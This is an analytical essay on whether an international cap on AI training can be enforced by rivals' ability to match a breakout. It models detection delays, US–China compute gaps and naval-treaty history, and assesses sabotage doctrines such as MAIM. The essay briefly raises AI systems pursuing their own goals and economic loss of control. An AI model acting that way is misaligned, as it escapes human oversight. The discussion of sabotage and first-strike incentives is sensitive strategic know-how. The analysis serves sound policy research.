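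Checking a finding before responding reduces false alarms but uses up the time left to respond. In Gan's model, a one-month delay between the finding and the response brings the end of the agreement forward from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay brings it forward to month 10.9. So a government that spends two months confirming its evidence loses more than it would by tolerating the false alarms in the previous example. A good compromise might be to clear data centres and recall staff while checking, though a rival could mistake this for a breakout.

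A 1989 US government assessment of how to verify a START treaty distinguished between collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and having a response ready in time. Judging violations is probably the hardest of these for AI, because an oversized training run could be part of a careless product launch or the start of a breakout. A government might also make that judgment harder on purpose. AI Frontiers suggests that a country hiding its progress would spread disinformation to seem further behind than it was.

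These problems are less serious for matching than for sabotage. AI Frontiers was criticising a plan under which rivals would disable each other's most threatening AI projects, with missiles if necessary. Bombing a data centre because of a false alarm may start a war, but a government that restarts its own training can stop again when it learns of the mistake, as long as the other side hasn't actually started racing in response.

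### How long a breakout would take now

AI may already be making breakouts faster. In September 2026, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI reported that experiments per researcher had reached their highest level since it began counting in January 2025, and that agents had taken over much of the troubleshooting. People still set research priorities, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

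Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability. In July, the evaluation group METR (2026) cited estimates that AI had made researchers around two to four times as productive. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that the gain at Anthropic is probably more than twofold, because its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI.

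In the earlier example, a breakout took 12 months and the rival needed four months to detect it and restart. If AI doubled the speed of research, the breakout would take six months and the rival would restart with two months to spare. If AI quadrupled the speed, the breakout would take three months and the rival would restart a month too late. So the twofold and fourfold estimates lead to opposite conclusions about whether mutual latency works.

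Higher productivity doesn't necessarily mean faster research, though, because research also depends on compute for experiments. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's compute grew at the same time as its use of agents, which makes their effects hard to separate. A hidden programme would have far fewer chips than OpenAI, so it would probably gain less from adding AI researchers.

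In early November, METR published an assessment of how fast AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to a summary by Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, and thought there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. Mutual latency requires each country to know roughly how long its rivals would take to break out. Although Anthropic gave METR access, the public still has to rely mainly on METR's judgment, and a rival government would normally have much less evidence.

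Forecasts are similarly uncertain. In late October, the AI Futures Project's forecasts of the time from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field had medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. If a breakout took the median time, a cap at the start of that stretch would leave a rival time to respond even if it took several months to notice. But these forecasts are for developers working at full speed, and a large compute overhang could shorten the stretch enormously. In Forethought's calculation for Plan A, a one-year run-up shrank to two weeks. By Gan's rule, deterring a breakout with a two-week window would take about 0.83 findings a month, and each country would lose 15 times what it gains from the cap.

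Faster AI research also leaves fewer scientists who might blow the whistle on a secret programme or be recruited by intelligence agencies. Scher points out that a covert project currently needs both compute and human experts, but will need only compute once AI can do the research. AI could also help inspectors, for example by reading all the code at a declared laboratory and reporting only possible violations, so that no foreign inspector sees trade secrets. That helps at laboratories inspectors already know about, where detection is easiest. A cap signed before AI takes over most research would therefore be easier to police than one signed afterwards, particularly against hidden programmes.

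## Equal and unequal starting positions

Most of the examples so far assume that the country responding to a breakout is as capable as the country that started it. In the 12-month example, the defector's head start was only four months because both countries worked at the same speed. Real rivals differ in how many chips they have, how quickly they can get more, how good their algorithms are, how many skilled people they employ and which models they can start from.

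Chips already in data centres probably matter most in a short race, because nobody can build a large data centre in a few months. If quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, as Gan assumes, a country with a quarter of the defector's chips would need 24 months instead of 12 and would finish 16 months behind. A country with a sixteenth would finish 40 months behind. Better algorithms or espionage could make up some of the difference. A country that stole the defector's finished model after a month would be only a month behind, although it would still need chips to run many copies.

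Inequality also weakens the premise that every party prefers the cap to a matched race. In Aarne and Petrie's main example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the cap, and racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Two equal countries would each expect a matched race to be worth 0.675 times as much as the cap. If one of them were 90% sure of winning, it would expect the race to be worth about 1.2 times as much as the cap (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9), and its rival would expect about 0.14 times as much. The stronger country would then break the cap even if its rival matched it the same day.

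Unequal terms could make a cap acceptable to both the stronger and the weaker country. If the cap is worth 2 in total and the parties can divide that value freely, a split of 1.4 to 0.6 leaves both better off than a race. The weaker country gets a poor deal but has little to bargain with.

### Why closer rivals have less time

In Gan's model, rivals have less time to respond to a breakout when they start out more alike. In the main example, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader, because its own research is only as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute. If the follower has as much compute as the leader and relies entirely on its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months. This is less than the six-month lag because the follower can repeat the leader's work with more chips than the leader had when it did that work.

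Deterring this follower would take 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for in Gan's example. If monitoring cost half as much, they could sign a cap, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months before the window became too short again.

A gap in compute can substitute for a gap in capability. For a follower that copies nothing, these are the shortest lags at which the two countries could start a cap at Gan's baseline monitoring cost:

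| Follower's compute, compared with the leader's | Shortest lag |
|---|---|
| Equal | 11.6 months |
| Half | 7.3 months |
| A quarter | 4.9 months |

If the countries are also equally capable, a secret programme puts the defector ahead on its first day. No amount of monitoring can deter a breakout if a slight lead is enough to win. Gan therefore considers defectors that need a larger lead, measured by the progress a full-speed programme would make in a given number of months.

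| Lead that would be decisive | How long equals could sustain a cap |
|---|---|
| 6 months | They could not start one |
| 9 months | 5.7 months |
| 12 months | 12.4 months |
| 18 months | 22.8 months |

The shortest decisive lead that allows a cap is 6.9 months. Parties that start out equal and think a three-month lead would be decisive would need much cheaper monitoring for a cap to be possible.

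These results don't show that inequality is good for mutual latency. It gives the leader more time to catch a follower breaking out, but it doesn't help the follower catch up with the leader, and Gan assumes that countries can match each other. In Gan's model, a follower caught breaking out ends up in a race that gives each country half of the strategic control, even though the follower in the main example has a tiny research programme. Gan also assumes that the follower has 12 months to answer a breakout by the leader. If growing compute shortens that window too, and a 12-month lead is decisive, the cap ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

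Gan also tries unequal stakes. If the leader gets 55% of strategic control instead of 50%, both under the cap and in a race, the follower has less to lose by cheating, and the cap lasts until month 10.8. At 60% it lasts only until month 2.9, and at 45% it lasts until month 25.7. Once the pause has started, the follower has less time than the leader in which it could be caught, so satisfying the follower helps a treaty more than satisfying the leader.

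This is in tension with the lopsided split above, which gave the stronger country more so that it would not race openly. A treaty between unequal countries has to offer the leader enough to give up a race it would probably win and the follower enough to give up cheating. There may be no division that does both, especially if the leader is very confident of winning.

### Sharing technology with the laggard

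*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a different bargain, in which the leader shares some of its technology and the laggard stays out of the race. This preliminary working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI does not appear to have been published in a journal.

In the model, two countries accumulate discoveries until one reaches transformative AI, which ends the game. Each discovery is useful in itself, but research can also cause accidents that hurt both countries. Under the bargain, the laggard stops research, and the leader hands over one older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap stays constant. If either country breaks the bargain, both race from then on.

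Such a deal is sometimes easiest when the laggard has no hope of winning. But if ordinary AI is valuable enough, the laggard would keep doing research however far behind, and a leader sure to win would have no reason to share. The gap then has to be neither too small nor too large. In one of their examples, the deal works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing.

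Surprisingly, raising the cost of losing the race can help here. That cost is 4 per period in the example. When Stafford and Trager cut it to 1, the leader no longer fears losing enough to share, whatever the size of the gap, and the deal fails.

In the model, the leader can also pay the laggard money instead of sharing technology. This works in some cases, but the gap keeps growing while the payments continue. Eventually the laggard can't credibly threaten to race, so the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this won't accept the deal. Sharing technology avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to race. As with mutual latency, the laggard's ability to restart enforces the leader's promise.

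However, the leader in this model crosses the threshold, so the bargain supports a single developer that shares its technology rather than a cap. The gap result might apply to a cap, since a leader under a cap also needs a reason to comply, but nobody seems to have worked that out.

Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected, including several that American intelligence had judged able to build a bomb within a decade, and the final treaty promised them civilian nuclear technology. On Stafford and Trager's reading, the superpowers made concessions because some of these countries were close to being able to build a bomb. Some scholars doubt that the US meant the treaty as a trade, and there is evidence that civilian assistance made recipients more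 likely to pursue weapons.

Related models suggest that near-equal positions carry risks too. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that when rivals are highly hostile, a laggard close behind will cut corners on safety to gamble on getting ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Both findings concern races already under way, but they affect how frightening a race between near-equals would look.

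### Where the US and China stand

The US is ahead of China on most measures, and by much more in chips than in models. In *America and China*, a November 2026 essay for Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang puts the American labs' lead at six to nine months and US compute at roughly seven times China's. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that the lag was several months or more. Many of the best Chinese models have open weights, which anyone can download and run, so a country without a leading lab could start its breakout from about the Chinese level.

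The largest data centres are further apart in computing power. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, based on chip sales and a count of cooling units in satellite images. Only two other Chinese sites seem likely to match or slightly exceed it. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power as the Huawei site. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its best chips by the end of March 2026, which together would provide only about 60% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

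In the hypothetical case with a threshold of 10^27 operations, Colossus 2 could finish the training run in about 10 days and Horinger in 143 days if their chips ran at full speed. Suppose each country needs three months to detect a breakout and one month to restart.

| Who breaks out | Defector finishes | Other country finishes |
|---|---|---|
| The US, on Colossus 2 | Month 0.3 | Month 8.7 |
| China, on Horinger | Month 4.7 | Month 4.3 |
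| China, on three sites of that size | Month 1.6 | Month 4.3 |

If China used only Horinger, the US could notice three months late and still finish first. If China linked its three largest sites, it would win by almost three months. If the US broke out and China answered with Horinger alone, the US would win by more than eight months. Crossing the threshold would actually take much more than one training run. If it took a year of research at the American pace, a country with a seventh of the compute would need about 32 months by Gan's rule, on top of the six to nine months it is already behind.

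RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argues that export controls affect a whole AI ecosystem more than any single training run. China could probably gather enough compute for one enormous run, but it would find it harder to gather enough for all the experiments leading up to that run, or to run thousands of AI researchers afterwards.

A country's latency also depends on how its chips are divided among its companies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that Google, probably the American company with the most compute, has about 15% of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI has 5–10%. China as a whole has about 15%, but DeepSeek has barely 1%. A Chinese national project that pooled two thirds of the country's chips would therefore have about as much compute as OpenAI. These shares are rough and somewhat old, but they suggest that China's latency depends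 a lot on whether its government could take over the companies' data centres quickly. The US could pool its chips too, which would restore its advantage.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, has probably helped Chinese labs stay close. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists a crackdown on distillation, along with export controls, among the reasons the Chinese lag might grow to nine months. Distillation would be little use for matching a breakout, because it requires access to the stronger model, and a government breaking a cap in secret would be very unlikely to sell that access. A country that had relied on distillation would then have to steal the model or do the research it had skipped.

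The hardware gap is unlikely to close soon. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. At the moment Huawei is mostly short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could make for it that year, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. *Huawei Horinger* (Epoch AI, 2026) projects that Horinger will grow to about 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, still far below what Colossus 2 has now.

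American export policy could change this much faster. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. The article uses this as an argument against selling them. A government that wanted mutual latency would have to consider selling them so that its rival could punish it for breaking the cap. It is hard to imagine Congress agreeing. Current policy is much closer to the position of Anthropic, one of the leading American labs, which argues that the US and its allies should avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

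Latency between the US and China is mostly one-sided in late 2026. The US could match a Chinese breakout, perhaps within months. China could match an American one only if the threshold turned out to be a modest distance away, if it stole the American model, or if it had pooled its chips in advance.

The same inequality gives inspectors more time to catch a Chinese breakout. By Gan's formula, China would need 10 to 13 months to catch up with a paused US if it had a seventh of the compute, started six to nine months behind and did no copying. At the baseline monitoring cost, that would support a cap for 8 to 14 months. This covers only the danger of a Chinese breakout, and China has good reason to ask what would stop the US from doing the same.

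### The interwar naval treaties

The great naval powers faced a similar problem after the First World War. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the US, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. They also agreed to build almost no new ones for ten years.

Japan had asked for 70% of the American total and got 60%. Some of its admirals thought this was too little to defend the western Pacific, but the navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, accepted it because Japan could not win a building race against American industry. In return, the US and Britain agreed not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific, which made their larger fleets less threatening to Japan. The US accepted limits even though it could have outbuilt everyone, because Congress did not want to pay for the ships. So a party that is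 sure to win a race may still prefer to avoid it, particularly if racing is expensive and unpopular at home.

The limits on battleships lasted about 14 years. By the 1930s, many Japanese officers saw the ratio as a humiliation, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty. It then built two battleships of more than 60,000 tons each, against the old limit of 35,000, and hid their true size from the Americans until well into the Second World War.

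America's ability to outbuild Japan did not deter Japan from leaving the treaty, partly because America was slow to respond. In 1940 Congress voted to expand the navy by about 70%, but most of the new ships could not arrive before 1943. Japanese planners expected their fleet to peak at about 70% of American strength in late 1941 and fall to about 30% by 1944. That forecast was one reason Japan attacked when it did. A weaker country that sees a much larger rival starting to match it may decide its best chance is to fight before the rival finishes building.

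Naval limits had an important advantage over a cap on AI, because countries had more warning that a rival was abandoning them. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that spies could watch, and Japan left the treaty openly. The parties to an AI cap probably wouldn't get even two years' notice.

### Caps among three or more parties

A third capable country makes a race less attractive to a defector if everyone matches. In Aarne and Petrie's inequality, a perfectly matched race among n equal countries gives each a 1/n chance of winning. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, winning has to be worth more than 2.2 times as much as the cap to tempt a country to defect when there are two countries, 3.3 times when there are three and 5.6 times when there are five. But more countries may also have to share the benefits of the cap, which makes winning worth more in comparison and could cancel this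 effect.

With more parties, the threat can also fail in more ways. Each of the others might hope that another country will bear the expense of responding and the risk of racing. The country that responds may also be one the rest don't trust. For example, India would gain little security if China matched an American breakout. If inspectors have a 1% chance each month of wrongly accusing any given country, the chance of at least one false accusation in 36 months is about 52% with two countries and 84% with five.

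Few countries could join the latent group now. Almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Gulf states and American allies have some of the rest, but they depend heavily on American chips. A country with 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to complete a training run that Colossus 2 could do in 10 days. Britain or Japan would therefore probably have to rely on an American promise to match a Chinese breakout, as they already rely on American nuclear weapons, and would have no way to match an American breakout.

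France and Italy did not accept the 1930 London Naval Treaty's limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The treaty therefore let the US, Britain or Japan exceed its limit if shipbuilding by a country outside the limits threatened it, and let the other two increase theirs in proportion. An AI cap could copy this clause, but each increase would bring all the parties closer to the threshold.

MIRI would rather keep outsiders far behind. It proposes that members deny non-members advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, ban imports of their AI services, and discourage researchers from moving to non-member countries. An outsider's stock of chips would shrink over time as they wore out and became obsolete. The plan looks feasible if the US, China and their main suppliers are all members. MIRI concedes that better algorithms outside the agreement could eventually cancel the members' advantage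 in compute, but thinks this would take many years for a country with few chips.

MIRI warns that members who have their own chips, and doubt that they can stop a rogue project, might abandon the agreement and join the race. Mutual latency depends on the threat of that response, but MIRI regards it as a way for the cap to fail. MIRI would also require a member that leaves to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own large clusters, so that it has no breakout capacity afterwards.

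MIRI proposes to attract countries that have little chance of building advanced AI themselves by offering help with costs and access to the members' supervised computing clusters for beneficial uses. This might be enough for countries that mainly want the economic benefits, but it has the same weakness as the payments in Stafford and Trager's model. Once an outsider has fallen too far behind to race, the members can cut off its access without much fear of how it will respond.

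## Offence, defence and what happens once one party breaks out

The calculations so far give a defector's lead in months. Whether a four-month lead is harmless or fatal depends on what the leader can do to its rivals in that time and whether they can protect themselves. That depends mostly on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a given level of technology makes it easier to attack or to defend.

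### When a late match is good enough

Suppose a country that crosses the threshold needs F months to build something that could disarm its rival. The rival crosses L months later and then needs G months to protect itself. The weapon is ready in month F and the protection in month L + G, so the match comes in time if

L < F − G.

The table applies this to the four-month head start from the earlier example.

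| Time to build the weapon (F) | Time to build protection (G) | Longest head start a match can make up for | Result with a four-month head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 12 months | 12 months | The rival is safe with 8 months to spare |
| 12 months | 10 months | 2 months | The rival is vulnerable for 2 months |
| 6 months | 8 months | None | The rival is vulnerable for 6 months |

If the weapon takes six months to build and the protection takes eight, matching fails even when both countries cross on the same day. For two months each could disarm the other, and whichever attacked first would have the advantage. This would badly weaken crisis stability, which is the absence of pressure to act first when a conflict looks near. Extra latency would not help, because it only shortens L.

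These figures assume that the rival waits for its own superintelligence before protecting itself, but it could start some protective work as soon as it has a warning. If a breakout takes 12 months and building a weapon takes another 12, the weapon is ready in month 24. A rival that discovers the breakout in month 3 and immediately starts ten months of protective work finishes in month 13, though it has to guess what to protect against.

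### What nuclear weapons still protect

The political scientist James Fearon argues in effect that F is close to infinite for the weapon that matters most, one that could disarm a nuclear power. He means his argument, published in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, to cover superintelligence as well as AGI.

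A country can escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying all its enemy's weapons first or by stopping the ones launched in reply. To destroy them first, it would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden stockpile at about the same time, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse. An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would destroy them all only 37% of the time. AI might improve those odds, but the defender can add decoys, move its forces at random and cut its command systems off from outside networks. Fearon mentions a suggestion that countries could put their missile submarines in lakes such as Superior and Baikal, where submarine hunters can't reach them. A missile shield would have similar problems, and an enemy could smuggle bombs in instead.

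Fearon therefore doubts that even explosive economic growth would let a country conquer a nuclear rival. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of the US population, but its nuclear forces make it very hard to invade.

If Fearon is right, a defector would not gain a decisive advantage whether or not its rival matched the breakout, so mutual latency would deserve little credit for preventing one. Matching makes a difference only if the defector's lead would be decisive without it but not with it. In the 12-month example, the defector leads by four months if its rival detects and matches the breakout, and by 13 months if nobody notices until it finishes. A prompt match therefore saves the rival if a lead must reach eight months to be decisive. It doesn't help if two months is enough, and it is unnecessary if the lead must reach 20.

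His argument has several gaps. He concedes that an AI capable of highly effective mind control would be a different matter, though he finds this fanciful. He takes no position on AI systems that pursue their own goals, which are the main reason most supporters want a cap. His argument also does not cover countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally. I also think nuclear threats work better against invasion than against a gradual loss of control. A leader who would risk nuclear war to stop an army might not risk it to stop foreign AI systems from taking over most of the economy.

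### Why a short lead might be decisive

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that a state with the only superintelligence could develop "superweapons" and hold a strategic monopoly over everyone else.

A party that breaks out could extend its lead through an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the speed of inventing new weapons would matter more than any one weapon. It quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year or a month. If a decade's research took a year, a four-month head start would be worth more than three years of research at the old pace. If it took a month, the same head start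 would be worth 40 years.

However, Fearon points out that factories, production lines and training exercises come between a research idea and a deployed weapon. Michael Mazarr, who edited the 1997 volume on virtual nuclear arsenals, also expects progress towards superintelligence to be gradual. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that no single moment will offer the chance of absolute hegemony, because AI will advance faster in some fields than in others and many discoveries will take years to become useful.

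Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that a large gap will open. They think China could probably steal an American model, and that nuclear powers could harden their systems against an AI-enabled first strike. A commenter defending *Superintelligence Strategy* replies that a small gap in time could still become a large gap in capability if a recursion made progress fast enough. That seems right, so the size of today's lead, whether six months or nine, is weak evidence of whether the same lead would be decisive later.

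Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it undermined nuclear deterrence and improved military capability too quickly for other states to keep up or interfere. They also think developers are most likely to lose control of AI when progress is fast. So if other parties can't match a breakout because a short lead is decisive, winning the race is also unusually dangerous.

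The risk of catastrophe might deter a defector, but it would have to be high. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a party that is sure to win and values winning three times as much as keeping the cap will defect unless that risk is above 67%.

Winning the race to advanced AI might also be worth less than it seems. RAND researchers argue that countries that lose the race could pull ahead later if they were even modestly better at managing AI's risks and recovering from accidents. This could happen only if the winner left its rivals alone for long enough.

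A lead of weeks or months looks unlikely to let one nuclear power disarm another if the weapon has to be built in a factory, but it looks more dangerous if the weapon is software.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

A cyberattack needs no factory, so F might be a few days. G then matters most, because defenders have to find and repair the same flaws.

Hendrycks and colleagues think AI often favours attackers here, partly because of patch lag, the delay between finding a flaw and fixing it. Power grids and hospitals often run old software that their operators can't easily replace or switch off. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, judges that existing models can already mount sophisticated cyberattacks. That is evidence about finding and exploiting flaws, but repairs also depend on people, who have to test each fix, release it and get the owners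 of the affected machines to install it.

Suppose a defector's new AI finds 1,000 flaws in its rival's critical systems that weaker models had missed. The rival crosses the threshold four months later and finds the same flaws. If its engineers then fix half of the remaining flaws each month, they would need ten months to get down to one.

| Rival crosses | Rate of repair | Time until one flaw is left |
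|---|---|---|
| 4 months later | Half every month | 14 months |
| 1 month later | Half every month | 11 months |
| 4 months later | Half every week | About 6 months |

Repairing flaws about four times as fast helps this rival much more than matching four times as fast. Countries can also practise fast repair under a cap. They could use permitted models to fix old flaws and make their systems quicker to repair, though the most dangerous flaws would presumably be those that only a stronger model can find.

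Cyberattacks alone would probably not give a defector a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. Fearon notes that disabling command systems would be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up with physical strikes or overthrow the government. If both sides had AGI, each would worry that the other had got into its systems, which would make complicated military operations look riskier and might discourage war. Fearon says that if only one side had an AI that could remove every intrusion from its own networks while disabling the enemy's command systems, its conventional forces could become much more effective, at least in the short run. He doesn't know whether that is realistic. He guesses that AGI would favour defenders in conventional fighting, because attackers have to cross open ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire.

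### The pressure to strike first

A country that expects to lose the matching race can either attack its rival's project or start its own breakout before the rival does.

Katzke and Futerman describe how a government might persuade itself to attack a rival. It would rather avoid nuclear war, but it might judge that a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike would not cause one, and that the risk was better than permanent insecurity. It would have to act before the rival finished. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state that is militarily strong but falling behind in AI may feel pressure to use its strength before losing it. Japan reasoned similarly when it decided to attack in 1941, before American shipbuilding caught up.

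Latency lets a state respond to a rival's breakout by matching it instead of attacking. Suppose the state values keeping its independence at 1, losing it at 0 and a major war at −1. Suppose also that an attack on the rival's data centres has a 30% chance of starting a major war and, if it doesn't, a 60% chance of working. The attack is then worth 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.12, so the state would prefer matching if that gave it more than a 12% chance of keeping its independence.

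If a deniable cyberattack carried only a 10% risk of war, it would be worth 0.44, and matching would be better only if its chance of success were above 44%. The states most likely to attack are therefore those that can't match, and they will probably choose attacks they can deny.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that such decisions depend on leaders' beliefs about AI, which may be wrong. He lists many possible targets, including chip factories, power supplies and the researchers themselves. Low odds of success may not deter someone from an attack that has almost no downside. He adds that China might have no interest in attacking. It could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it could and try to make better use of the technology.

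In Root's model of the US and China, adding powerful new weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the relationship less stable. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Mueller, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anybody else is to AGI. A cap set just below AGI could keep countries in that period for years, so they would need very good information about each other's progress to avoid the danger.

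The other alternative, breaking out early, is tempting because of suspicion. Gan's minimum level of monitoring gives monitors a 32% chance of catching a breakout, which is just enough to deter a country that is certain its rival is honest. With the same baseline payoffs, the required chance rises if the country suspects that its rival has already started, assuming monitors are equally good at catching either side:

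| Suspected chance that the rival is already breaking out | Chance of detection needed to keep the cap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 32% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 50% | 42% |

Mild suspicion makes little difference here, because a country that holds back might still catch its rival cheating and match it, and because Gan's payoff for failing to notice is fairly generous, at 0.6. If that payoff were 0, an even chance that the rival cheats would raise the required figure to 53%. Reciprocal fear is therefore most dangerous where a lead is decisive.

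### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that states will want to attack each other's AI projects and try to use this threat as a source of stability. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They envisage escalation from covert interference with training runs, through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, to broader hostilities. They argue that if every state expects this, none will make a serious bid for a monopoly. They reject both a voluntary halt and a race by one country to achieve dominance first. Unlike a matching breakout, successful sabotage would leave no state across the threshold.

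MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could strike first without suffering devastating retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM is a weaker deterrent than the comparison suggests. AI progress is gradual and partly invisible, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable, and a cyberattack is much less certain to succeed than a retaliatory strike from a submarine. Threats of sabotage can also be deterred. The US said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might decide that letting the US reach superintelligence was less risky than sabotage.

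MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects mainly to drawing the red line at fully automated AI research. That is very late to intervene, and models approach it by small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

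MIRI also thinks sabotage would delay a project without stopping it. Developers can restore a saved copy of a model, and the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian enrichment equipment, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In exercises where participants played the US and China, the two sides often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed the projects down. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

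Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these criticisms treat MAIM as retaliation, when it is pre-emption. It therefore doesn't require a force that can survive a first strike, and a state may fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. They also say that a red line can be useful without being precise. The US has never specified how bad a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. They blame the danger of misjudged attacks on the race itself, which would tempt states into sabotage with or without a doctrine.

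The reply is convincing on attribution and on the general danger of racing. It is weaker on Wildeford and Delaney's point about escalation, since a state planning sabotage still has to worry about how its target will respond. Hendrycks and Khoja also assume that a recursion would take months or years. That may be true for a first attempt under today's conditions, but Forethought's two-week breakout, which assumed a large compute overhang, would leave no time for several steps of escalation.

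A cap would solve part of MAIM's problem by giving it a clearer red line. A limit of 10^24 operations, checked by inspectors, is far easier to apply than a judgment about whether AI research has become fully automatic. MIRI recommends moving in this direction by aiming deterrence at advanced chipmaking or large concentrations of compute.

### Whether sabotage helps a matching country

If sabotage only delays a defector, that seriously weakens MAIM but not mutual latency, because the delay gives the other country time to match the breakout. In the 12-month example, the other country discovers the breakout in month 3, with nine months of the defector's work left. On Gan's assumption that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, disabling 11% of the defector's chips would delay it by about two weeks. Disabling 52% would delay it by four months, eliminating its head start.

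If mutual sabotage destroyed half of each country's chips in month 4, the defector would finish in month 15.3 and its rival in month 21. The head start would grow from 4 months to 5.7, because each country would do all its remaining work more slowly and the rival would have more left to do. The countries would have more time to negotiate, which might be worth having, but matching would be less effective.

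A defector could also attack first. If it disabled half of its rival's chips just as the rival restarted, and lost none of its own, it would win by nine months instead of four. Mutual latency therefore needs enough of each country's computing capacity to survive an attack. MAIM, by contrast, requires AI projects to stay vulnerable, so Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening them in ways that rivals could see as an escalation.

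Mazarr would build that resilience by hiding, dispersing and defending parts of the AI industry, and would add formal promises by the US and China not to pre-empt each other's progress. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry, along with the means to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons, instead of racing or trying to slow AI down. Both proposals would make matching more dependable. But inspectors under a cap most want to find hidden and dispersed chips, so defending declared sites and stocking spare parts for them seems better than secrecy.

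Sabotage supports mutual latency if it is limited, hits only the defector's project and comes from a country that is also preparing to match the defector. But a general policy of keeping everyone's data centres easy to destroy puts the capacity to match at risk.

### How a failed cap restarts the race

A cap could also collapse without anyone planning a breakout. Suppose two countries have kept to a cap for three years when inspectors find an undeclared site with 8,000 H100s in one of them. The owner claims to be a drug company that made a paperwork mistake. Like the hidden 10,000-chip site in the earlier example, this site could break the compute limit within days but would need years to reach the threshold.

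This site alone is not an emergency, and there is time to send inspectors, question the staff and examine the machines. But Aarne and Petrie note that one secret data centre makes people wonder how many others there are. It would help to have an agreed procedure under which a violation of this size leads to an inspection and a penalty but not to a restart, and to let the accused country volunteer extra access, including to sites nobody has mentioned.

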